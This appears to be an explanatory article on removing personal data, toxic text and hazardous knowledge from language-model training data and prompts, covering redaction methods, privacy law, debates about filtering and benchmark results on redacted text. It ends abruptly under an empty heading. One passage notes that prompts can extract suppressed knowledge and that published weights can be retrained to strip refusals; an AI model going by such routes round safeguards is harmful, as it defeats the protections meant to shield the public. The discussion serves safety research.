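# How removing sensitive content from prompts and training data changes what language models do

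## How sensitive content is removed before a model sees it

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, and can then answer questions, summarise documents or sort records. The writing it learns from and the messages people send it contain patients' names, home addresses, insults and sometimes instructions for doing serious harm. Developers, hospitals and companies therefore run software that deletes or rewrites sensitive content before a model trains on the text or reads it. Any such automatic process is called scrubbing.

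Sensitive content includes several kinds of information. One is personally identifiable information (PII), which means details that identify a person, alone or in combination. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) separates direct identifiers, such as a name or telephone number, from quasi-identifiers, such as gender or physical appearance, which identify someone only in combination. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, issued for comment in July 2026, give the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both.

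Toxic language is text that people judge abusive, sexual, threatening or hateful. Hazardous knowledge, such as a method for growing a dangerous virus, may be accurate, politely written and about nobody in particular. An organisation may also treat demographic traits such as race, sex and age as sensitive and withhold them from a model in the hope of fairer decisions, a practice known as attribute hiding. These differences affect how well software can remove each kind of content. For example, software can recognise a telephone number by its format, but whether a remark is an insult may depend on who says it to whom.

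### Where scrubbing happens

Pretraining is a model's first, large-scale training on general text, much of which developers copy from the web with automatic scrapers. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, recommend removing personal data at several points. Before collection, developers should exclude certain types of site, such as social networks whose users are mainly minors. During and after collection, they should filter out details with a fixed format and, where feasible, replace real personal data with invented data or codes. Early removal matters because, as the EDPB notes, personal data is hard to delete from a trained model.

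Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model responds. It is often fine-tuning on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as one hospital's notes or one company's emails. In the fine-tuning pipeline that Lukas and colleagues describe, developers first scrub the text and remove duplicate records. They can then train the model with a method that limits the influence of any single record.

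The last place is the prompt, the text a user or a program sends to a finished model. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, put their software between the code that assembles the prompt and the call to the model, because copies of the prompt go to the model's provider, the application's logs and the traces that engineers keep for debugging. Many systems also run a guardrail, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe during use, without changing their wording.

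### A redaction pipeline, step by step

Engineers usually call this software a redaction pipeline, although it often replaces a name with something more informative than a black bar. The pipeline that Yashwant and colleagues built processes résumés before they reach a language model, and its parts are typical.

A recruiting service knows whose résumé it is processing, so its software first searches the text for that person's full name and each part of it, regardless of capitalization. It then uses regular expressions, short formulas that describe the shape of a string. For example, three digits, two digits and four digits joined by hyphens make a US social security number. Good patterns also check the neighbouring words. The résumé pipeline treats a number as a ZIP code (the US postcode) only after a two-letter state code, and a date as a date of birth only after "DOB" or "Date of birth",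 so the years of someone's employment stay in.

Other people's names have no fixed format, so finding a referee whose name isn't already in the system requires named-entity recognition (NER), in which a trained model labels parts of a sentence as persons, places, organisations or dates. The résumé pipeline needed fixes for two NER errors. The model sometimes extended a person's name past a line break into the address below, so the software now cuts each name at the end of the line. The model also labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack", a warehouse tool, as a person, so a short stop-list now prevents the software from removing such words.

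By this point, two detectors may have marked overlapping text, such as "Ruth Cole" and "Cole". The software sorts the marked spans by where they begin, putting longer spans first when they begin at the same place. It then goes through them in order and skips any span that overlaps one it has already accepted, so it keeps "Ruth Cole" and discards "Cole". Without this merging step, the software would try to replace the same letters twice.

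The résumé pipeline then replaces each distinct value with its own numbered tag, so "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" in the heading and "Andre Kowalczyk" further down both become [PERSON_1]. But it matches whole strings, so "Andre" on its own becomes [PERSON_2]. The model then sees two tags for one man and has to infer from the context that they belong together.

If the answer needs the real values, the service can restore them. It keeps a private table that matches each tag to its value, and it replaces tags such as [PERSON_1] in the model's answer before the user sees it. This works only if the model copies the tag exactly, and it can't fix errors the model made because it didn't have the value. Values scrubbed from training data are not restored in this way.

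Detection is the weak point in removing sensitive content. Named entity recognition (NER) models need labelled examples from the field in which they will be used. Lukas and colleagues noted in 2023 that no publicly available NER model would tag a description of someone's appearance, because recognising it requires understanding the passage. Entries in medical notes can also be ambiguous. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, mentions the entry "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio.

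### One sentence, five ways

What the model loses depends heavily on what the software writes in the gap. Take an invented line from a clinical note:

"Elena Marsh brought Ruth Cole to the clinic in Tucson on 3 March 2025, and Marsh said that Cole had stopped taking insulin."

| Method | The sentence afterwards | What it still tells a reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | "brought to the clinic in on, and said that had stopped taking insulin." | Somebody stopped taking insulin. How many people were there is unclear. |
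| Typed placeholders | "[NAME] brought [NAME] to the clinic in [PLACE] on [DATE], and [NAME] said that [NAME] had stopped taking insulin." | People, a place and a date were involved. Either person could be the patient. |
| Numbered placeholders | "[NAME_1] brought [NAME_2] to the clinic in [PLACE_1] on [DATE_1], and [NAME_1] said that [NAME_2] had stopped taking insulin." | The person who was brought in is the one who stopped taking insulin. When and where are unknown. |
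| Surrogates | "Julia Hart brought Nora Blake to the clinic in Denver on 21 March 2025, and Hart said that Blake had stopped taking insulin." | Who did what is intact. The names, the place and the date are false, and nothing marks them as false. |
| Generalisation | "One woman brought another to a clinic in Arizona in 2025, and said that the woman she brought had stopped taking insulin." | Everything is true, but too coarse to show which week or which town. |

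Redaction means removing a detail or covering it with a mark that carries none of its content. Deletion is the simplest form, but a uniform mark shows where something is missing. Lukas and colleagues used the same mark for every kind of detail to maximise privacy, accepting some loss of utility, which is how well a model does its task on scrubbed text compared with the original.

A typed placeholder shows what kind of detail was removed without revealing its value. Numbering the placeholders also distinguishes different people, provided the software can link a surname to the full name that appeared earlier. The résumé pipeline matches whole strings, so it would give "Elena Marsh", "Ruth Cole", "Marsh" and "Cole" four different numbers, even though they refer to only two people. Some systems use a fixed code for each value across a whole collection, such as one computed from the name by a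 mathematical function. The same person then has the same code in every document, which helps a model follow that person's history. As Lukas and colleagues point out, this also helps an attacker, because clues about the person accumulate under a single label.

A surrogate is a realistic invented value that replaces a real one. If a hospital moves every date in a patient's record by the same number of days, the intervals between visits stay the same, although the days of the week may change. *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health* (Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues, 2024) reports that Providence, a US hospital group, keeps notes in more than one form. In one version, software has obscured the identifiers and shifted the dates, masking any date it could not shift. Another version has obscured identifiers but keeps the true dates.

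Generalisation is easiest in a table. HHS illustrates it with four patients: a boy of 15 with diabetes, a woman of 21 with influenza, a man of 36 with a broken arm and a woman of 91 with acid reflux. Removing the gender column, changing the ages to "under 30" and "over 30", and dropping the last digit of each ZIP code leaves two pairs of rows, with only the diagnosis differing within each pair. Statisticians call such a table 2-anonymous. A table is k-anonymous if each record matches at least k people on the features that an outsider could use to identify someone. Free text has no columns, so software that generalises a clinical note has to rewrite sentences.

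### Filters for whole documents and for single tokens

Replacing individual details works well for names and dates but less well for toxic or hazardous text, because removing one word from a threat, for example, usually leaves it threatening. Developers therefore often remove the whole document from pretraining data.

The simplest tool is a blocklist, which removes any text containing a listed word. It is fast and anyone can inspect it, but it doesn't account for how a word is used. It removes a page where someone insults another person with a slur as well as a page where the target describes hearing it.

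A classifier is a trained model that scores a document, say between 0 and 1, by how closely it resembles examples that people have labelled as toxic or dangerous. The developer then picks a threshold and discards everything that scores above it. Suppose a woman posts the messages her former husband sent her, and the classifier scores the page at 0.7. The page is removed from the training data if the threshold is 0.5 but kept if it is 0.9, so choosing the threshold is a policy decision as much as a technical one. Either tool is commonly called a toxicity filter when it targets abusive, sexual, threatening or hateful text.

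Token filters work on a finer scale, marking unwanted tokens (words or pieces of words) within a document and leaving the rest available for training. During training, a model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the model according to its error. The program can ignore errors on the marked tokens, so that the model still reads them as context but isn't trained to produce them. Or it can hide those tokens so that the model never reads them.

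### Counting the mistakes

All of these methods miss some sensitive content and remove some content that isn't sensitive. Precision is the share of removed items that were sensitive, and recall is the share of sensitive items that were removed.

A batch of letters might contain 50 identifying details. Suppose the software removes 48 items, of which 40 are identifying details and eight are harmless words, perhaps "Parkinson" in the name of the disease. Precision is 40 out of 48, or about 83%. Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and ten details remain in the letters. If engineers lower the software's threshold for removing an item, and it then removes 60 items, 47 of them correctly, recall rises to 94% and precision falls to about 78%.

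A missed name exposes the person it belongs to, while a wrongly removed word withholds information from the model and whoever relies on its answer. The figures also depend on what is counted. Yashwant and colleagues treat a value as leaked if it survives as a whole word anywhere in the output, so a name that the software catches nine times and misses once is a leak. Counting each occurrence separately would give 90% recall for the same output. The same arithmetic applies to document filters, where the items are whole pages.

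### What the law asks for

De-identification means removing identifiers from medical records, usually to meet a legal standard. In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) sets that standard. The rule's text, in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations), gives two ways to meet it.

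Most automatic tools follow the Safe Harbor route, which lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove: names; places smaller than a state; dates more exact than a year; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; social security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; certificate and licence numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people, and all ages over 89 are grouped as "90 or older".

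In the sentence about Ruth Cole, the hospital must therefore remove Cole's name and "Tucson" and shorten "3 March 2025" to "2025", but it may keep "Arizona". It must also remove Elena Marsh's name if she is Cole's sister, because the list covers the patient's relatives, employers and household members. It may keep Marsh's name if she is a nurse at the clinic, since HHS confirms that the list does not require removing the names of doctors or other staff.

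Besides removing the listed identifiers, the hospital must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS gives the example of a patient whose record mentions that he is a former president of the state university. The other route, expert determination, does not use the list. A qualified person analyses the data, concludes that the risk of the expected recipient identifying someone is very small, and documents why. HHS says that both routes leave some risk of identification, and that the loss of information may make the data less useful.

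The test in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is whether somebody could still identify the person; there is no comparable list. The regulation distinguishes pseudonymised data from anonymous data, which people treat as the same in everyday speech. Article 4(5), quoted in Korff (2025), defines pseudonymisation as processing data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the holder keeps separately and protects. Numbered placeholders with a private table of real values fit this definition well. According to DSGVO-Portal's *GDPR Recital 26*, data that someone could link back to a person using such information still counts as information on an identifiable person. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which relates to no identified or identifiable person.

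The same file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), concerns an agency that passed coded comments from shareholders to the auditing firm Deloitte. The court held, under the parallel regulation for EU institutions, that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data in every case and for every person. The EDPB draft applies this idea to a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. Because the institute decides for itself how to use the excerpts, the question is whether it could identify the patients.

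Under the draft, however, data held by a contractor working only on the hospital's behalf is assessed from the hospital's point of view. If a hospital keeps the table and sends prompts with numbered placeholders to a model provider that acts only on its instructions, the text would seem to remain personal data for both.

The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing anonymity. No record should show a unique combination of attributes, nobody should be able to link a record to information about the same person elsewhere, and nobody should be able to draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual from the data. Data that meets all three is safely anonymous, and a failure on any of them calls for closer analysis. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. The law may still change. During the consultation, the law firm SKW Schwarz noted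 that EU institutions were discussing changes to the GDPR that affect the concept of personal data.

### Four ways scrubbing can change behaviour

Scrubbing can remove a fact that the task requires. If every date in Ruth Cole's record is replaced with the same tag, a model cannot work out how long she went without insulin. Ralevski and colleagues warn that hiding dates and locations may change what a note means.

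Replacing two names with the same tag can also merge identities. *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (Pal, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) explains that this makes it harder for the model to tell the people apart. The model may then wrongly conclude that Marsh is the diabetic.

Scrubbing can leave sentences full of brackets and capitals, which are rare in ordinary prose. A model trained on ordinary prose may handle these sentences worse, even when they still contain every fact it needs.

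Filters on training data can leave whole subjects out of what a model learns. A model trained on almost no text about domestic abuse may fail to recognise it when a user brings it up. It may also fail to represent a group that a user mentions if its training data included almost nothing by members of that group.

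## Four views on removing sensitive content

Researchers and companies disagree about how much these losses matter and what developers should do instead of scrubbing. Most published arguments support one of four positions. Some people would remove sensitive content by default, while others would keep it and control the model later. A third group objects that filters determine which people a model learns about. A fourth holds that nobody can judge a detail without knowing who will receive it and why.

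### Remove by default

The simplest reason for filtering is that models imitate their training text. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (2024) argues that web text contains abuse and a model trained on that text may produce abuse, so developers should keep abuse out of the training data. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) proposes cleaning the whole corpus before training, so that anyone who later trains on it needs no further detoxification. It acknowledges that strong cleaning can weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity and make a model's writing more formulaic.

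The fullest version of the argument concerns dangerous biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered such material out of pretraining data, and an accompanying article, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, sets out the reasoning. (EleutherAI is a research group that builds and releases open language models.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Post-training mostly teaches a model to hold back what it has learned. The knowledge stays in the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and users keep finding prompts that bring it out.
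2. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further and remove its refusals. The developer cannot recall the copies.
3. A model that never learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it agrees to every request.
4. Filtering out one dangerous subject takes little computing power and barely affects what the model learns about other subjects.
5. Developers should therefore remove the dangerous material before pretraining, as the first safeguard among several.

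EleutherAI was surprised that its models still did about as well on most general tests, even though its filters removed a good deal of harmless text. The group came to think that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering". That remark is about biology papers, so it gives a hospital no particular reason to think it can delete dates from its records without harm. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering offers limited protection, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt.

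The worry with personal data is that models will leak it. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and Brown, Lee and colleagues point out in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that they are especially likely to memorise unusual passages, which are often the private ones. Methods for extracting such passages also keep improving, so people may later extract more from a model that leaks little today. Deleting a telephone number before training prevents the model from leaking it, provided no other copy remains in the training data.

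OpenAI acts on this reasoning. In April 2026, it released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks PII, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reported. OpenAI says that it wants to make strong privacy protection easier to build in from the start, and that the model can run on a user's own machine, so users don't have to send text elsewhere for cleaning. OpenAI (2025) also says that the tool can tell a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details, so removal by default need not mean removing every name. The company filters training data for its own models too. According to its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, GPT-6 Astra's training data went through safety filtering and processes that reduce personal information.

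For many data holders, the law largely determines whether they must remove sensitive content. A US hospital that wants to release records as de-identified must comply with HIPAA, no matter how useful the missing details would have been to a model, and the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines also favour early removal. Other laws require less. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a disclosure in which the company acknowledges that some personal information may remain in its data despite its efforts.

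### Keep the content and control the model afterwards

Fewer and fewer people use models that have only been pretrained, so Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that developers should judge training data by how the finished product behaves, after post-training and any other controls. A filter that makes the pretrained model politer might still make the finished product worse.

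Li and colleagues base their explanation on how a model represents concepts. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, which one can picture as positions in a space with many dimensions. Earlier research suggests that a concept often corresponds to a direction in that space, so that toxic passages lie further along one line than harmless ones. But a model has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so some directions overlap. They call a concept entangled when its direction lies close to another concept's. If the direction for toxicity nearly coincides with the direction for anger, a developer who pushes the model away from toxicity will also push it away from angry but legitimate complaints.

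The argument depends on two further premises. The first is that a model forms a distinct direction for a concept only if it has seen enough examples, which a heavily filtered corpus doesn't provide. The second is that post-training bypasses the mechanism that produces toxic text without erasing it, so controlling the mechanism precisely matters more than trying to delete it. If both are true, a developer who removes almost all toxic text from the training data may make toxicity harder to control. Li and colleagues tested this by training small models on varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Adding more of this text made toxicity easier to control, but only up to a certain amount.

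They ask developers to test how the choice of pretraining data affects a model instead of assuming that removing bad data improves it, though they don't recommend keeping everything. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reaches a similar position on stories and discussions about AI systems. Adding invented documents in which AI behaves well improved a model more than removing discussion of AI that behaves badly. The paper suggests that developers may still have to filter out especially harmful examples.

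Meta left toxic text in the pretraining data for its Llama 2 models so that they would suit more tasks, including the classification of hate speech (*Llama 2*, 2023). It also observed that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples in later safety training. As a result of leaving the toxic text in, according to the report, nobody should deploy the models without significant safety tuning.

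EleutherAI and Li and colleagues both start from the fact that post-training hides what a model has learned without erasing it, but they draw opposite conclusions. EleutherAI wants to keep the model from ever learning the material, while Li and colleagues want the model to learn it well enough that a developer can steer the output away from it. Which of them is right may depend on who controls the finished model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep its controls in place, but once the weights are public, other people can switch those controls off and use the model's clear concept of toxicity for their own purposes.

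### Filters decide whose lives a model learns about

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption, shared by both of those positions, that a filter can pick out harmful text. Research on hate speech has found that classifiers reproduce the stereotypes of the people who labelled their training examples. Blocklists fail because text by or about gay and transgender people, sex educators and sex workers shares vocabulary with pornography and abuse, and because some queer writers use old insults as names for themselves.

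One sentence in their collection praises a drag queen in a story and says the character is surely a stand-in for the late activist Sylvia Rivera. Automated systems flagged the sentence as harmful, but the human annotators would have kept it.

The wider argument is that a model learns about a group largely from text that mentions it, so the model has less to learn from if filters remove those mentions more often than mentions of other people. Many products then add a guardrail, which may suppress the same mentions again when a user types them or the model writes them. Stranisci and colleagues call the result epistemic erasure, meaning that the model can no longer draw on the group's experiences and points of view. Whoever sets up the filter has therefore made a decision about representation, perhaps without noticing. The audit by Stranisci and colleagues found that mentions of transgender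 people, women and Central Americans in particular were over-flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, had already concluded that filters reduce harmful content but, as a side effect, make vulnerable groups scarcer in the data.

The audit goes beyond the usual complaint about false alarms. Its annotators considered both the harm a sentence might do if it stayed and the harm its removal might do, whereas a toxicity score measures only the first. For example, an advertisement for sexual services may treat sex workers as goods, which is a reason to remove it, but removing every such text would leave almost no mention of sex workers as people with an occupation.

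Stranisci and colleagues also don't want to abolish filters. They complain that current filters often miss private information and explicit hate speech, and they worry that opponents of hate-speech laws will misuse their findings. They ask developers to publish their word lists along with how often each list flags text about different groups, consult members of those groups, and test filters for over-flagging.

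The same concern is also political. *Position* (2026) warns AI safety researchers that they are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. It notes that data filtering lets whoever uses it suppress anything they consider unwanted, and cites a 2024 *Financial Times* article reporting that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and compiling a set of keywords. Someone who filters or manipulates public data could also influence models built by other developers without those developers knowing.

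A supporter of removal can reply that these problems come from bad filters. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classification to be a tractable engineering problem, and a filter that distinguished a slur from a reclaimed slur would resolve much of the complaint. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as harm to a group, and Stranisci and colleagues argue that machine learning cannot determine that without the judgement of the people concerned.

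### Judge by context

Sometimes a text doesn't contain enough information for even a perfect reader to decide whether a detail is private. This follows from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) in response to public surveillance. Her *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) restates the theory as four theses.

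Her starting point is that privacy means the appropriate flow of personal information, not secrecy. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because the information is going where it should. Her second thesis is that flows are appropriate when they follow the norms of a social context such as medicine, education or friendship. These norms may be laws, but many are unwritten, like the expectation that a friend won't repeat what you said about your marriage.

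Under the third thesis, a complete norm must specify the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as with consent, in confidence or under a judge's warrant. Changing any one of the five can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. In the invented clinical note, Elena Marsh tells the clinic that Ruth Cole has stopped taking insulin. If Marsh told Cole's employer instead, the sender, subject and type of information would be the same, but Cole would have good reason to be angry. Nissenbaum has become increasingly inclined to add a sixth element, how the recipient uses the information, partly because a company can acquire data by buying the firm that holds it.

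A theory that relied only on established norms would condemn every new practice that broke with custom, so the fourth thesis provides a test for the norms themselves. The test covers whose interests a flow of information serves or damages, how the flow affects values such as fairness and political freedom, and whether it supports the purposes of the context. Patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or stay away, which makes it harder for medicine to serve its purpose. The test can also justify overriding a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to health officials. Nissenbaum still favors established norms by default because she thinks they usually reflect a settled compromise. She grants that critics may find this naive, since powerful people have shaped many customs to suit themselves, but she hopes the test will identify those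 customs too.

Brown and colleagues apply the theory to training data. They argue that scrubbing assumes someone can specify private information in advance, recognise it and remove it, which isn't true of most secrets in ordinary writing. If Alice texts Bob about her divorce, deleting all her messages could still leave a reply in which Bob repeats the news, and deleting their whole conversation could leave a later one in which he tells Charlie. These messages might not contain anything that a list of identifiers would catch. Even published text can violate someone's privacy, because people sometimes post another person's details to harm them. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that its writers explicitly intended for public use, which shows that judging by context can be stricter than scrubbing as well as more lenient.

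For prompts, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, imagine three users. Tao writes casual emails in a second language and wants to avoid sharing needless identifying details, so simple scrubbing is good enough. Avery is planning for a marathon and fears targeted advertising, which a list of exercises and meals could lead to even with no name attached. Sasha summarises confidential company documents, where the secret may be a product or a price. Adapting a tool to such different needs takes effort from users, who must understand their own situation. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that no single tool can be both effortless and right for everybody.

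One objection is that an imperfect default protects more people than a menu of options they never open. Ganesh and colleagues accept that a baseline can be useful if its makers state its limits. Without that warning, they say, users may feel safe and share things they would otherwise keep private. They would prefer developers to test privacy tools in particular settings and run separate services for uses such as healthcare.

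A more mechanical way to account for the task is data minimisation, the principle of disclosing no more than a purpose requires. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) implements this as a search that starts with the least revealing versions of a prompt and tries slightly more informative ones until the model's answer is good enough. Which details stay in the prompt therefore depends on the question and the model. The search might remove a date when the user wants a translation but keep it when the user asks how long a patient went without treatment. In the paper's tests, the search allowed far more protection than current practice usually gives.

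Nissenbaum, however, explicitly refuses to equate privacy with data minimisation, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, criticise language-model researchers for confusing the two. A prompt with minimal detail can still go to the wrong recipient, and it can be appropriate to share a full medical history with a doctor. They also object to treating legal compliance as the norm, because photographing a stranger on a train may be lawful and still violate their privacy. Software can carry out minimisation, but minimisation covers only part of what people mean by privacy. Contextual integrity covers more of it, but Ganesh and colleagues concede that turning the theory into a practical tool remains difficult.

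### Where the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement disappears once developers specify which content they want to remove. For Llama 2, for example, Meta excluded websites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals, but it didn't filter out toxic text, because it wanted the models to be useful for classifying hate speech and wanted to avoid what it called "accidental demographic erasure". The training data thus followed three of the four views. Li and colleagues' argument is compatible with removing personal information such as telephone numbers.

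If a woman posts threatening messages from her former husband, a developer could replace both names and keep the rest of the page. The model could still learn what threats in a marriage look like, and her account of them would stay in the data. Even with the names replaced, Brown and colleagues would want to know whether she wrote for the public or for a small support group.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their position can be reconciled with Li's because filtering works against dangerous knowledge, while the case for exposure applies only to propensities, such as a readiness to insult people or go along with harmful requests. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of training documents, so filtering them out can leave a gap that the model cannot easily fill. A propensity doesn't depend on such knowledge. They call this speculation, but if it is right, a developer could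 remove methods for altering viruses from the training data and leave insults in.

Cases are harder when a passage is sensitive and useful for the same reason, like the dates in Ruth Cole's record or a page of sexual health advice that contains words on a blocklist. Any decision about such a passage leaves someone worse off, and the choice between the views depends on facts.

### The questions on which they part

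- **How much does the task suffer when details disappear?** Removal by default is easy to defend if a model answers nearly as well without them. If the damage varies greatly from task to task, that favours judging by context.
- **Does a model need exposure to harmful text in order to recognise and refuse it?** Li and colleagues' position depends on this, and the answer may differ between insults and biology.
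- **Whom do filters remove?** Occasional mistakes spread evenly across the population would be a nuisance. Mistakes that fall mainly on a few groups would support the charge of erasure.
- **Does hiding a trait such as race or sex make decisions fairer?** A model can't use a trait directly if it never receives it, but it may infer the trait from other details, or need it to judge a medical case correctly.
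- **How much privacy does removal buy?** The losses are hard to justify if a reader can still work out who the person is from what remains.
- **Can replacing a detail avoid the loss that comes from deleting it?** If an invented name or a shifted date protects the person and leaves the text usable, developers may not have to choose between privacy and performance nearly so often.

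## What redacted prompts do to answers and to the reading of intent

How much redaction worsens an answer depends mostly on whether the question needed the removed details. Pal and colleagues at Amazon Web Services compared original and redacted text across a wide range of tasks in November 2024. Newer models have replaced all the ones they tested, so the exact percentages are dated, but some of the losses would be the same for any model.

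The team ran each text through the tagger in spaCy, a free language-processing package, and replaced what it found with unnumbered placeholders that showed the type of item removed. They removed the names of people, places and organisations, dates and times, email addresses, sensitive numbers such as credit card numbers, and the titles of films and other works.

### Small models trained on redacted text

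Pal and colleagues first fine-tuned and tested two small models, BART and GPT-2, using three pairings of training and test text. The baseline used original text for both. The second pairing used redacted text for both, as a company might if it scrubs all its data. The third used original text for training and redacted text for testing, which is roughly what happens when a company sends scrubbed prompts to somebody else's model.

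The pairing made no real difference to judging whether a film review was favourable, with BART scoring 93.7%, 93.7% and 93.6%. Redaction did more harm when the task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. BART fell from 90.4% to 83.8% when only the test questions were redacted, but only to 88.5% when the training questions were redacted too. Names matter in this task, since "How far is Leeds from York?" and "How far is Lima from Cusco?" become the same question once every city turns into [PLACE]. But training on redacted questions removed most of the loss, which suggests that much of it came from unfamiliar text and not from missing facts.

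Training on redacted text didn't help BART find answers in a passage. On SQuAD 2.0, where a model must mark the words that answer a question or recognise that the passage has no answer, BART's score fell from 74.9% to 60.2% without redacted training and to 57.7% with it. On a pronoun task, BART scored 47.9% in all three pairings. That task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about as well, and the steady score is no evidence that redaction was harmless.

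### Larger models answering redacted questions

For the larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, Pal and colleagues did no training. They gave each model a few worked examples, then a question in its original or redacted form. These are some of the scores, in per cent, before and after redaction:

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge whether a film review is favourable | 95.8 → 95.5 | 93.9 → 93.1 | 86.5 → 86.6 |
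| Judge what caused an event | 69.0 → 63.0 | 67.0 → 65.0 | 42.8 → 42.2 |
| Find an answer in a passage | 65.8 → 57.8 | 68.3 → 51.4 | 46.1 → 30.5 |
| Grade-school arithmetic | 96.9 → 44.6 | 57.6 → 25.5 | 45.3 → 19.0 |
| Work out a date | 92.8 → 40.6 | 90.8 → 19.6 | 40.4 → 13.2 |
| Track five shuffled objects | 100 → 8.8 | 98.4 → 4.0 | 27.6 → 18.0 |

The tagger had changed more than four fifths of the film reviews, yet Claude lost only 0.3 points, because a reviewer's opinion is usually expressed throughout the review. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) reports a similar result. After its software had rewritten reviews and tweets to hide personal details, a classifier recognised their sentiment about as well as in text from rival rewriting methods, or better. In Pal's tests, redaction also did fairly little harm to answers to questions about causes, although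 it changed 91% of those questions.

Some of the other losses may look small only because few questions contained anything to redact. On a test of adjective order, Claude went from 99.6% to 99.2%, but only 4% of the questions contained anything to redact. Averaging in unchanged questions can also make a large loss look smaller. In puzzles about putting seven objects in order, Claude fell from 83.5% to 64.7%, a drop of about 19 points, though the tagger had changed only half of the puzzles. If Claude did as well as before on the unchanged half, it lost about 37 points on the rest.

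GPT-4o's score of 57.6% on the original arithmetic looks strangely low beside Claude's 96.9%, but I think this is due more to the set-up than to the model.

### A puzzle that nobody can solve

The shuffled-objects result is the most extreme, and a small invented example shows why:

"Ana has the red ball, Ben has the green ball and Cleo has the blue ball. Ana and Ben swap. Then Ben and Cleo swap. Which ball does Ana have now?"

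After the first swap, Ana has the green ball and Ben has the red one. The second swap gives Ben the blue ball and Cleo the red one. It doesn't involve Ana, so the answer is green. With every person redacted, the puzzle becomes:

"[NAME] has the red ball, [NAME] has the green ball and [NAME] has the blue ball. [NAME] and [NAME] swap. Then [NAME] and [NAME] swap. Which ball does [NAME] have now?"

Each of the two swaps could involve any of three pairs of children, and the question could be about any of the three children, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible stories. The children always end up with three different balls, so red, green and blue are each correct in nine of the 27. *Operationalizing Data Minimization* found that stronger models need fewer details, but neither a model nor a person can do better than guess here. Numbered placeholders would make the puzzle solvable again.

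Guessing among five objects would be right about 20% of the time, so Claude's 8.8% and GPT-4o's 4.0% are worse than chance. Probably both models often declined to choose, which counts as an error in an accuracy score even when it is the sensible response. Mistral's 18% is close to chance, but its score on the original puzzles was only 27.6%, so it did not have far to fall.

### Leaving in what the task needs

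Pal and colleagues then repeated the worst-affected tasks with Claude and a weaker redaction that left in the kinds of detail each task depended on. Scores recovered from 44.6% to 90.1% on arithmetic and from 8.8% to 95% on tracking five objects.

These two recoveries have very different implications for privacy. In the arithmetic problems, the software still removed the names of people, places and organisations. Claude had presumably lacked times, dates and other figures, so a company could protect identities with a fairly small drop in score. In the shuffling puzzles, the score recovered because the names stayed in, which doesn't help anyone who wants to hide them. In a similar test about who is telling the truth, the tagger had found only names, so the "weaker" redaction removed nothing.

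Scores on questions that require counting or calculating from a long passage recovered only partly, rising from 54.2% to 79.3%, compared with 92.1% on the original text. Pal and colleagues suspect that the names of people and organisations, which they still removed, matter in that test.

They also suggest discarding the records with the most placeholders when somebody else has already redacted the data. This raised scores on SQuAD and arithmetic. The method may suit a developer choosing test data, but a customer-service department can't ignore the customers whose messages contain the most names.

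### How far to trust these results

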